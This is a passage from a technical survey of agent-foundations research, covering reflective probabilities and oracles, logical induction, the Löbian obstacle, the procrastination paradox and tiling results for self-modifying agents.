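Oesterheld's program also cooperates with FairBot. PA can prove from the program's code that it cooperates if FairBot does, and by Löb's theorem PA can then prove that both cooperate. The program works less well with three players, because each simulation may then start two more and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared source of random numbers, so that the simulations all stop at the same depth.

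Simulations can go wrong, and an error deep in a chain can travel all the way up. The following calculation is the author's own, not Oesterheld's. Suppose that each time a program reads the result of a simulation, it mistakes cooperation for defection, or the reverse, with probability δ. Let x be the chance that the program cooperates with its copy. It cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it cooperates if the simulated copy cooperated and it read this correctly, or if the copy defected and it misread this:

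x = ε + (1 − ε)[(1 − δ)x + δ(1 − x)].

Solving for x gives

x = [ε + (1 − ε)δ] / [ε + 2δ(1 − ε)].

Without misreading, x is 1 for any positive ε. With δ = 0.01 the results are:

| ε | Average number of simulations | Chance of cooperating with a copy | Chance of cooperating with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

One misreading turns cooperation into defection for every program further up the chain, unless a second misreading reverses it. At ε = 0.01, a chain contains about one misreading on average, and as ε shrinks, the probability of cooperation approaches one half. When the error rate δ is much smaller than ε, the chance of a mistaken defection is about δ/ε, so ε has to be well above δ to keep mistaken defections rare.

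Misreading also gives players a reason to be more forgiving. At ε = 0.1, a program that always cooperates earns 1.98 against Oesterheld's program, while another copy of Oesterheld's program earns only 1.92, so two copies are no longer in equilibrium. A designer could have the program ignore some of the defections it sees. Filan noticed that this amounts to raising ε, which also shortens the chain but makes the program cooperate more often with defectors.

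## Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An agent that relies only on proofs cannot prove that its own reasoning is reliable. An agent that assigns probabilities to statements can be 99% sure of something it cannot prove, which seems to avoid this problem. But it can also assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and some of those statements are paradoxical.

### A sentence about its own probability

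Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when the agent gives G a probability below 30%. In symbols, G ↔ P(G) < 0.3, where P(G) is the probability the agent gives G. If the agent's language has a symbol for P, the diagonal lemma, used earlier to prove Löb's theorem, shows that such a sentence exists.

Suppose that the agent reasons consistently and knows its own probabilities exactly, so it is certain of every true statement about them.

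1. If P(G) is below 0.3, the agent is certain that it is. It is therefore certain of G, so P(G) = 1.
2. If P(G) is 0.3 or more, the agent is certain of that. It is therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0.

Both cases contradict themselves, so the agent cannot give G any probability at all.

This is the liar paradox with "probable" in place of "true". Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a partial solution by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They found that a language can contain its own probabilities if the agent knows them only approximately.

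Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. When P(φ) is exactly 0.3, the agent is certain that the value lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and also between 0.2999 and 0.3001. But even all such statements together do not make the agent certain that the value is exactly 0.3.

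Conversely, if the agent gives any positive probability to "P(φ) is at least a and at most b", then that statement is true. Otherwise P(φ) would be below a or above b, and the agent would be certain of that instead.

Now take G again:

1. If P(G) is below 0.3, the agent is certain that it is, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
2. If P(G) is above 0.3, the agent is certain that it is, so P(G) = 0, a contradiction.
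3. So P(G) is exactly 0.3. The agent is certain only of ranges around 0.3, and each of them includes numbers on both sides, so it can't conclude that G is true or that it is false.

Since G is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3", the agent gives that statement a probability of 0.3 too. It thinks there is a 30% chance that its probability for G is slightly below 30%. Its probability is exactly 30%, so G is false, but the agent never learns this.

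The proof that such probabilities exist starts from any candidate assignment of probabilities and lists the true statements about which ranges its values fall in. The next step is to find the assignments that give probability 1 to every statement on that list. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one assignment does this for its own list. The theorem applies only if the match between candidates and lists is preserved when taking limits, which is true for ranges but not for exact values.

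The proof gives no way to calculate the probabilities, and no program could calculate them, because sentences the agent's axioms prove get probability 1, sentences they refute get 0, and no program can reliably separate the two groups. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, shows that a program can approach such an assignment. Its guesses for each sentence get closer to the right probability, but nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. The construction resembles the chicken rule, since it keeps the underlying theory from proving much about the probabilities, and the post calls it "technical and not fundamental".

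The reflection principle allows for imprecision in the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs, but it does not make those beliefs accurate. The existence proof works for any consistent axioms, including Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. An agent with those axioms is certain of a falsehood and knows that it is certain.

Even this small imprecision can affect the agent's decisions. A statement with probability 1 keeps that probability when the agent supposes that an event with positive probability has happened, but it may not when the event has probability zero. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that is sure it will take the five gives probability zero to taking the ten. When it supposes that it takes the ten, the principle no longer guarantees that it knows its own probabilities even roughly.

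### Reflective oracles

When several agents predict each other, each agent's beliefs depend on the others' beliefs. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match; otherwise the second wins. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power and can read each other's code. If each could work out what the other will do, the second would choose the opposite of the first's choice, and the first would foresee this and switch to match.

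Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagined a device that lets such programs predict each other. A query to the device consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle, but it must finish with probability 1 and return either 0 or 1. The rules are:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle must answer yes.
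- If the probability is less than p, the oracle must answer no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than one half, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − r.

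1. If 1 − r is more than one half, the oracle must answer yes, so r = 1 and the program never returns 1, a contradiction.
2. If 1 − r is less than one half, the oracle must answer no, so r = 0 and the program always returns 1, a contradiction.
3. So 1 − r is exactly one half, and the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin.

With a threshold of 0.3 instead of one half, the same argument shows that the program returns 1 with probability 0.3, which is also the probability that Christiano's agent assigns to G. A program can find its own probability of returning 1 to any precision by querying successive thresholds, halving the range each time. But no query can confirm that the probability is exactly some value, because at that value either answer is allowed.

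Later versions also cover programs that may run forever. If a program returns 1 with probability 0.4, returns 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never finishes, the oracle answers as if the program returned 1 with one particular probability between 0.4 and 0.7.

### Choosing actions with an oracle

Fallenstein and her co-authors used the oracle to build agents that choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be the expected values of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability

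[u(1) − u(0) + 1] / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If u(1) is 0.8 and u(0) is 0.6, the program returns 1 with probability 0.6, the oracle must answer yes, and the agent takes action 1. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may choose at random.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, both players choose heads half the time, with the oracle supplying the randomness. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Game theory normally treats players as special objects listed in the description of a game, but here they are programs like everything else in their world.

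A slightly inaccurate oracle would do little harm in a single choice of this kind. Suppose it answers correctly except when the probability is within 0.01 of the threshold. By the formula above, the agent can then choose the worse action only if the two values differ by at most 0.02. If the oracle could be wrong about any query, the agent might lose the full difference between the best and worst outcomes and would have no way to notice.

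The agents also have to use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other and will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle might make all its users keep left, while another makes its users keep right. A driver who consults the first will be certain that the other driver will keep left, but they will crash if the other driver consults the second. Each oracle is right about the programs that use it, so inspecting either one would reveal no fault.

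### A grain of truth

An agent usually has to learn how others behave. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule can learn to play almost a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. Each player must start with a "grain of truth", a positive probability for the strategies the others actually use. Bayes' rule cannot correct a player who starts by giving those strategies zero probability, because the probability stays at zero whatever the player sees.

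It is hard to find a large set of strategies that avoids this mistake. Suppose two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then always defect. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so each player's actual strategy is in the set the other considers. If we add tit for tat to the set, the best response may no longer be in it.

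Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used the set of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. This set includes every strategy that an ordinary program can compute, as well as the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the set. A Bayesian agent normally has to be more powerful than what it predicts, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that agents in this set have a grain of truth even when they face equally powerful Bayesian agents.

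A grain of truth isn't enough if the players also have to learn the rules of the game, because an agent that wrongly believes an action is disastrous will avoid it and never find out otherwise. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that do this explore enough to learn, and eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. This corrects mistakes in the agents' beliefs, but in some environments an agent acting on a randomly chosen hypothesis may do something that can't be undone.

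An ordinary computer cannot run a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approach one. At stage *k*, the program gives approximate answers to the first *k* queries and checks whether they are consistent with what the programs in those queries do in their first *k* steps. It then tries to extend these answers to the next stage, and if it cannot, it goes back and tries different answers.

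In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it focused on games with unknown rules. They supplied a solution for Bayesian players in known games and extended the oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs. They also proved that programs can approximate all the strategies involved to "arbitrary but unknown precision". The unknown precision is a serious limitation for a decision with a deadline, because the approximation may still be wrong by then about the one query that matters.

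### A predictor that can learn from a partial pattern

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies the oracles to a single agent predicting a sequence of zeros and ones. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that predicts by combining many hypotheses, giving simpler ones more weight. In its usual form, the predictor is one of its own hypotheses, but no program can calculate its forecasts to a known precision, so a hypothesis built from those forecasts may not be among those the predictor considers. With a reflective oracle, a program can calculate the forecasts to any desired precision, and hypotheses built from them are always included.

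Suppose that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. Then no computable hypothesis correctly describes the whole sequence. But a hypothesis can predict the repeated bits and copy the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. This hypothesis is in the set, so the predictor does almost as well as the hypothesis.

Kusum's bound makes "almost as well" precise. Suppose that describing this hypothesis takes 100 bits, including a fixed overhead. The predictor's total extra loss on the repeated bits is then at most 100 bits. Giving the correct bit a probability of one half adds one bit of loss, so the predictor can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, however long the sequence is. The predictor therefore tolerates a limited number of real mistakes, but we can't tell from the bound when they will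 happen. The bound also depends on an oracle that never answers wrongly.

### Logical induction and its betting market

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements without an oracle. An ordinary computer can run it, at least in principle. The algorithm works like a stock market in which each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the agent's probability for the statement.

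The market is open every day, while a slow theorem-prover publishes more and more theorems. By day *n*, the prover might have published every theorem with a PA proof of at most *n* characters. Traders are programs that buy and sell based on the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not, across all outcomes that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A logical inductor is a market that no trader can exploit if the trader's running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

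For example, about one in ten digits of π seems to be a 7. If the price of a share in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" were always 20 cents, a trader could sell one share a day and gain about 10 cents a day on average. To prevent this, the price has to settle near 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

The algorithm simulates traders, gives them budgets and adds their orders together. On each day *n*, it searches for prices at which the combined order can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The total gain from these orders therefore never reaches $1.

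A paradoxical sentence could make this search fail. Let Gₙ be true exactly when its price on day *n* is below 30 cents. If a trader buys whenever the price is below 30 cents and sells otherwise, no price prevents it from profiting. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with prices. A trader who buys at 29 cents and sells at 31 must do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders can see prices only to finite precision, the same restriction Christiano's agent has on its own probabilities.

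The price of Gₙ on day *n* then approaches 30 cents as *n* grows. It stays so close to 30 cents that fast traders can't predict which side it will fall on, and the proportion of these sentences that turn out true keeps returning to about 30%.

### Self-knowledge and self-trust

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns what its own probabilities are. The result covers any list of sentences, one for each day, that a program can write out quickly, and any range of probabilities, such as 0.6 to 0.8. If the inductor's probability for the day's sentence is inside or outside the range by more than a small margin, the inductor becomes nearly certain which it is. Both the margin and the remaining doubt shrink towards zero over time. Christiano's principle gives complete certainty with no margin, but a program can carry out this version.

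A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, its probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above *p*, is at least about *p*. For example, an inductor that now gives φ a 10% chance would give it a chance of about 95% or more, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above 95%.

This trust has a sensible exception. Suppose φ is true exactly when the inductor's later probability for φ is below one half. Given that this probability will be one half or more, the inductor should conclude that φ is false, however high that probability is. The theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp condition "above *p*" with one that takes effect gradually around *p*.

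Logical inductors can become confident that the logic they use has no proof of a contradiction within a given length. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain by day *n* that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(*n*) or fewer symbols, though it never becomes certain that PA is consistent outright.

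### Recovering from mistakes, eventually

Logical induction tolerates real mistakes as well as imprecision. A Bayesian agent that gives a statement probability 0 can never revise that probability. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a logical inductor may temporarily be "100%" sure of something unwarranted, such as that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four, but that it always corrects such errors. It would still be a logical inductor if we replaced its prices for the first billion days with arbitrary numbers and left the later prices alone.

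But this also means that being a logical inductor guarantees nothing about the agent's beliefs on any particular day. An agent that has to make an irreversible decision on day 1,000 cannot infer from these theorems that its beliefs will be good by then. A good record so far doesn't guarantee this either. Demski's agent is an example, if it really would stop crossing the troll's bridge after many safe crossings. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues built has some bounds on how fast it improves, but they describe the bounds as poor and the algorithm as impractical.

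The market also cannot correct a mistake in the theorems it receives. Suppose a programmer gives the theorem-prover the axiom that PA is inconsistent, which is false but does not lead to a contradiction. Once the theorem-prover publishes the axiom, anyone who buys a share in it for less than $1 makes a profit in every outcome that still counts as possible. The price therefore approaches $1, and traders who rightly bet against the axiom lose their money.

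## Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs, but the theorems don't establish how soon. An agent about to build a successor has to decide whether to trust it before building it. The successor may be a separate machine or the same machine running new code. It will make decisions that its builder never reviews, so a single mistake in approving it can affect every decision it makes.

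### Approving a design without predicting its actions

Someone who writes a chess program that plays better than any human can't predict its next move, because if she could, she would play as well as the program. Yet the stronger the program, the surer she can be that it will win. The Arbital entry *Vinge's Principle* applies this to agents that build other agents. The builder has to approve the successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive or do.

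The builder can still reason about all the successor's possible actions together. In logic, as the entry *Vingean reflection* explains, this means mentioning those actions only in general statements, such as "every action the successor takes will be safe".

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if, when it has the chance to modify the other, it doesn't prefer to. A property tiles if an agent with that property trusts its later selves, so that the property repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. The definition of trust also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and an AI system deciding whether to let people act without interference.

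### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. In the simplest case, an agent has a goal G and a logic T. It takes an action b only if T proves "if b, then G", and it wants to build a successor with the same goal, logic and rule. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor takes an action b only if T proves "if b, then G".
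2. If T proves "if b, then G", then b does lead to G.
3. So whatever the successor does leads to G.

The agent can read line 1 off the successor's code. Line 2 is the statement □(b → G) → (b → G), and by Löb's theorem T proves it for an action only if T already proves that the action leads to G. To approve the successor, the agent would have to prove in advance that every action open to the successor leads to G, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. If T is sound, line 2 is true for every action, and the programmers who chose T presumably believe it, but the agent cannot use their reason for trusting its design to justify building another agent with the same design.

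*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a more realistic agent, the suggester-verifier, which meets the same obstacle. It has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever but unreliable component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and uses the fallback if it finds a fault. This design tolerates errors in the suggester well, because a bad suggestion at worst makes the agent miss an opportunity, provided that T is sound and the agent's description of the world is right.

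To accept a rewrite of itself, this agent must prove that the new fallback would do at least as well as the old one, and that the rewritten agent will do at least as well as its new fallback. The first claim is about the world, and the agent may well be able to prove it. The second requires the agent to believe whatever its successor proves. If both use T, then by Löb's theorem T can justify that belief only by proving that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback. Fallenstein and Soares remark that this would make the fallback the worst of all possible policies.

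The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves that doing so is better than continuing unchanged. The machine can't prove that either its current version or a rewritten version using the same logic is consistent. If the current version is inconsistent, it might accept a proof for any action, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore can't rule out that continuing unchanged would lead to the best possible outcome, so it can't prove that any rewrite is better.

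### Logics that weaken with each successor

The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker logic. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the statement "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Define T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that whatever T₆ proves is true, so it can approve a successor that uses T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

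An agent that starts at a higher level still reaches the bottom, only later. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, even leaving the code unchanged counts as a rewrite, because the agent at the next moment is a successor that the present agent has to trust. An agent that started a million levels up and made one decision a second would reach the bottom in less than twelve days.

### The button that nobody presses

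An endless chain of trust has its own danger, which Fallenstein and Soares illustrate with a button. An agent wants someone to press the button but doesn't care when. At each step it can press, or wait and face the same choice again at the next step. It reasons:

1. Suppose that I wait.
2. At the next step, I will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later.
3. Whatever I prove at the next step is true.
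4. So someone will press the button even if I wait, and I may as well wait.

The agent can repeat this reasoning at every step, so nobody ever presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. Each agent relies on the next one's proof rather than on an actual press.

An agent that uses ZFC can't prove line 3, so if its fallback is to press the button, it presses at once. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and warn that a cure for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. The chain of weakening logics meets this requirement. An agent that starts with T₇ can wait seven times, but the agent with T₀ can't justify waiting and presses, so the conclusions the earlier agents proved are true.

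Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of logics in which each proves that the next is sound. The logics are consistent, but Yudkowsky (2013) presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong which shows that if every logic in such a sequence includes Peano arithmetic (PA), then all of them have only nonstandard models and are therefore unsound. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such a model, somebody can press the button at a step that is numbered with one of these extra numbers and so comes after every step that will ever take place.

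A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* found the paradox hard to take seriously, because no real series of agents is infinite and many ways of reasoning fail in infinite problems. This is fair if the agents know of a deadline, because the last agent will press the button and the others can rely on it. But an agent with no deadline in its model can go wrong even in a finite world, for example by waiting at each of a thousand steps until somebody switches it off. The commenter also suggested a better reason to care about the paradox, since people see immediately that somebody has to press the button at some particular step, and a formal account of good reasoning should capture this.

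### Trusting claims that a counterexample would refute

An endless chain of sound logics is possible if each agent trusts its successor about fewer things. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one that she worked out with Paul Christiano. Each logic Tₙ consists of PA and a single extra axiom:

If n does not code a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

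For any particular n, PA can check whether n codes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, the answer is always no, so each logic proves that the next one is consistent. The logics avoid inconsistency because PA cannot prove this answer for every n at once, since that would prove ZFC consistent.

The proof that the logics themselves are consistent works by asking what would happen if ZFC were not:

1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a ZFC proof of a contradiction.
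2. PA can verify this, so the condition in Tₙ's extra axiom is false and the axiom adds nothing. Tₙ is just PA.
3. Then Tₙ₋₁ is PA plus "PA is consistent", Tₙ₋₂ is PA plus the consistency of that system, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all the systems in such a finite tower are consistent.
4. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
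5. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and would prove its own consistency by line 4. Only an inconsistent system can do that.
6. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too.

The later logics are then also consistent, because a contradiction in one would refute something the previous logic proves. They are all sound too, because their extra axioms are true.

An agent that has proved its successor's logic consistent can trust the successor's proofs that something never happens, provided a computer could check whether it has happened at any given time. Suppose the successor proves "the world is never destroyed". If this were false, the world would be destroyed at some time, and Peano arithmetic (PA) could prove this by following events up to that time. The successor's logic includes PA, so it would prove both the claim and its negation. The agent has proved that this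 logic is consistent, so it can conclude that the claim is true.

The argument works for any claim that a single checkable counterexample would refute. It doesn't work for "someone will press the button", because waiting for any finite time can't show that nobody ever will. The limit on trust therefore excludes the goal that caused the paradox.

Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that maximise utility, by discounting later rewards. If each step counts half as much as the one before, all the steps after the tenth make up less than a thousandth of the total, so the first few steps determine the total to within a known margin. The claim that an action is at least as good as the fallback then becomes a series of claims about finite stretches of time, and a computer can check each one if it can compute the rewards. Such an agent can approve an unlimited series of rewrites. However,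 its goal gives almost no weight to the distant future, which is a serious drawback if the designers want it to protect people for a long time.

### Probabilistic agents can procrastinate too

Christiano's reflection principle, which lets an agent know its own probabilities approximately, was partly an attempt to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares report that Fallenstein found in 2014 that an agent whose probabilities satisfy the principle can still put off pressing the button forever.

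The agents are numbered, and Eₙ is the statement that some agent after agent n presses the button. Agent n waits if P(Eₙ), the probability of Eₙ, is at least some level c, and otherwise presses. All the agents assign the same probabilities, taking this rule into account.

1. Suppose that P(Eₙ) is below c.
2. Eₙ₊₁ implies Eₙ, so P(Eₙ₊₁) is below c as well.
3. By the reflection principle, the agents are certain that P(Eₙ₊₁) is below c.
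4. They are therefore certain that agent n+1 presses, which makes them certain of Eₙ. This contradicts line 1.

So P(Eₙ) is at least c for every n, and no agent presses. The argument works if c is 1, meaning that agents wait only when they are certain of a later press. It also works if c is 0.99, so allowing for a 1% chance of failure doesn't make any agent press.

Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that let programs predict one another, permit the same failure. In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a program Bₙ is meant to return 1 if agent n or a later agent presses the button. It returns 1 if agent n presses. Otherwise it uses the oracle to return 1 with the same probability as Bₙ₊₁. Agent n must press if Bₙ₊₁ has any chance of returning 0; otherwise it may press or wait. The only consistent outcome is that every program returns 1 with certainty, but this can happen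 even if every agent waits. The oracle is then right about what the programs return, but the designer was wrong to treat a 1 as evidence that some agent presses, because each program only copied the next.

### Logics that give up introspection

Ahrenbach, who proved that a standard logic of belief fails for self-referring agents, also proposes two replacements, which he calls Löb-safe. Both drop positive introspection, the rule that an agent which believes φ believes that it believes φ. Without this rule, the usual derivation of Löb's theorem fails. Both also drop negative introspection, the rule that an agent which doesn't believe φ believes that it doesn't believe φ, because together with the other rules it would imply positive introspection.

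In exchange, the agent can believe that its own beliefs are consistent. Ahrenbach also restricts what it may believe. In the first logic, an agent believes φ only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows φ. The second logic has the weaker requirement that the agent's knowledge leave this possibility open. He rejects a stronger rule, that an agent which believes φ also believes that it knows φ, because it is overconfident and would restore positive introspection.

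Dropping introspection is reasonable for people, who often don't notice what they believe, but it is odder for a program that can check whether φ is on its list of conclusions.

The rules for knowledge have a more serious problem. Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true and the rule that it knows every theorem of its logic. Write KD for "the agent knows D", and let D be a sentence that the logic proves equivalent to ¬KD, "the agent does not know D". Then:

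1. KD → D, because knowledge is true.
2. KD → ¬KD, from line 1 and the equivalence.
3. ¬KD, from line 2.
4. D, from line 3 and the equivalence.
5. KD, because the agent knows every theorem. This contradicts line 3.

This derivation, which logicians call the paradox of the knower, uses no introspection. Ahrenbach's safety proofs hold for the axioms he lists, which include no sentence like D. But he argues that a logic for reflective agents must handle such sentences, and his logics of knowledge fail by that standard. The rules for belief avoid the derivation, since beliefs can be false and line 1 is not available. They still don't provide what the builder of a successor needs, because a successor's beliefs can be consistent but false.

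### Tiling results for updateless agents

Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues built on this to prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They chose agents that use updateless decision theory (UDT) because many other agents have an obvious reason to rewrite themselves.

In one example, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary agent refuses because paying would only lose it money. Before the toss, however, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average, so the ordinary agent would change its own code if it could. An agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy it would have wanted to commit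 to before the toss, so it pays without changing its code.

UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, with an action for every situation, while UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. UDT 1.1 always presses green, but UDT 1.0 may press red if it starts out believing that its other press will be red.

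For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues need to assume only that the situation is fair, meaning that rewards depend on how the agent behaves and not on whether it rewrote itself to behave that way. Every policy that involves rewriting then has an equally good alternative that does not, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

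UDT 1.0 does make its decisions separately. Demski and colleagues first prove that it tiles if the situation is fair and if the individual actions of any policy at least as good as the agent's own also look at least as good one at a time. This rules out the trap with the buttons, but they admit that the agent then trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. A second theorem replaces this with five narrower assumptions:

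- A self-modification forces exactly one action in one other situation, and the forced action is not itself a self-modification.
- Forcing an action is worth exactly as much as behaving identically on the outside and then taking that action unforced.
- The agent expects "whichever action turns out to be best there" to do at least as well as the best specific action it could name now.
- The agent is certain that the action which looks best there on its own is also the best one to combine with its present choice.
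- The agent is certain that it follows its own decision rule.

The proof compares a rewrite with an ordinary action. By the second assumption, the rewrite is worth the same as some ordinary action now followed by the forced action later, which can't be better than the best pair of actions. By the third assumption, the best pair is no better than the best present action followed by "whichever action turns out to be best". By the last two assumptions, this later action is the one the agent will take anyway, so some ordinary action is at least as good as the rewrite. The agent never has to know which action it will take later, so the theorem is consistent with Vinge's principle.

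Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and acknowledge gaps in them. The first assumption excludes most real rewriting, where one change can affect many decisions and lead to further changes. They expect to relax this assumption but not remove it, since an agent that learns from experience can't observe the full results of a permanent change in any finite time. They compare the third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and concede that it comes close to violating Vinge's principle. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which can lead to the paradoxes that Christiano's approximate self-knowledge was designed to avoid.

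### If the agent is only nearly certain

The last assumption is that the agent assigns probability 1 to following its own rule, but the agent may be wrong. Suppose a bug makes it choose the worst action in one situation out of a thousand, but it is certain it has no such bug. The theorem still applies, and the agent sees nothing to gain from replacing the faulty decision with a fixed one. A tiling theorem therefore shows that an agent will keep its design, even if the design is bad.

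An agent that allowed for such bugs might give only probability 1 − ε to following its rule. The last step of the proof then changes. Let R be the statement that the agent will follow its rule in the later situation, let a be an ordinary action now, and let E(u | a) be the expected utility of a. The earlier steps show that a rewrite is worth no more than E(u | a and R) for the best choice of a. If R is certain, this is the same as E(u | a). If R has probability 1 − ε given a, then

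E(u | a and R) − E(u | a) = ε × [E(u | a and R) − E(u | a and not R)].

The rewrite can therefore be better than every ordinary action, but by at most ε times the utility lost in a failure. If the chance of failure, ε, is 0.001 and a failure would lose 1,000 units of utility, the agent would give up at most 1 unit to fix its later action in advance. Weakening the fourth assumption from certainty to near certainty adds a similar term to this limit.

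The bound is small only if ε is small given the particular action. As with the troll's bridge, doubt can grow when an agent considers an action it rarely takes. An agent with a 0.1% chance of failure overall may have a 50% chance of failure given an action it takes 0.2% of the time, which would raise the bound from 1 unit to 500.

Losing exact tiling in this way is not obviously bad. Someone who expects to drink too much has good reason to hand over the car keys beforehand, and an agent that might malfunction has the same kind of reason to fix a decision in advance. But the agent may make that decision using the reasoning it has cause to doubt, and would then be unable to correct a mistake.

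The older proof-based model already allows for some failures. Fallenstein and Soares include a probability that something in the world will stop the successor from running as designed, and a value for that outcome. The agent weighs this like any other risk. It cannot allow for a fault in its own logic in the same way, because it relies on that logic for every proof, including proofs about risk.

An agent is safer if its estimates are always approximately right than if they are almost always exact but occasionally wrong by any amount. If an agent estimates the value of each action to within some margin, the action it picks is worse than the best one by at most twice that margin, however high the stakes. The possible loss from an arbitrary error has no such limit, even if the error is unlikely.

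Demski and colleagues prove their theorem only for the case of certainty, and work on the reflection principle suggests that a general approximate version would be hard to get. The post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that if an agent satisfies the principle and its probabilities are coherent, it must give probability zero to the claim that they are coherent and obey the principle.

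A commenter on the post proposed allowing a margin of error ε in what the agent believes about itself. Another replied that this works for one sentence at a time, but that the agent would need to believe a single statement covering all sentences. This commenter added that Christiano seemed to have a proof that this is impossible for small ε. A further comment sketched such a proof, using a relative of the liar sentence, and added that the proof might rule out only a slightly stronger principle. The commenters also considered varying the margin from sentence to sentence but found no rule for setting it.

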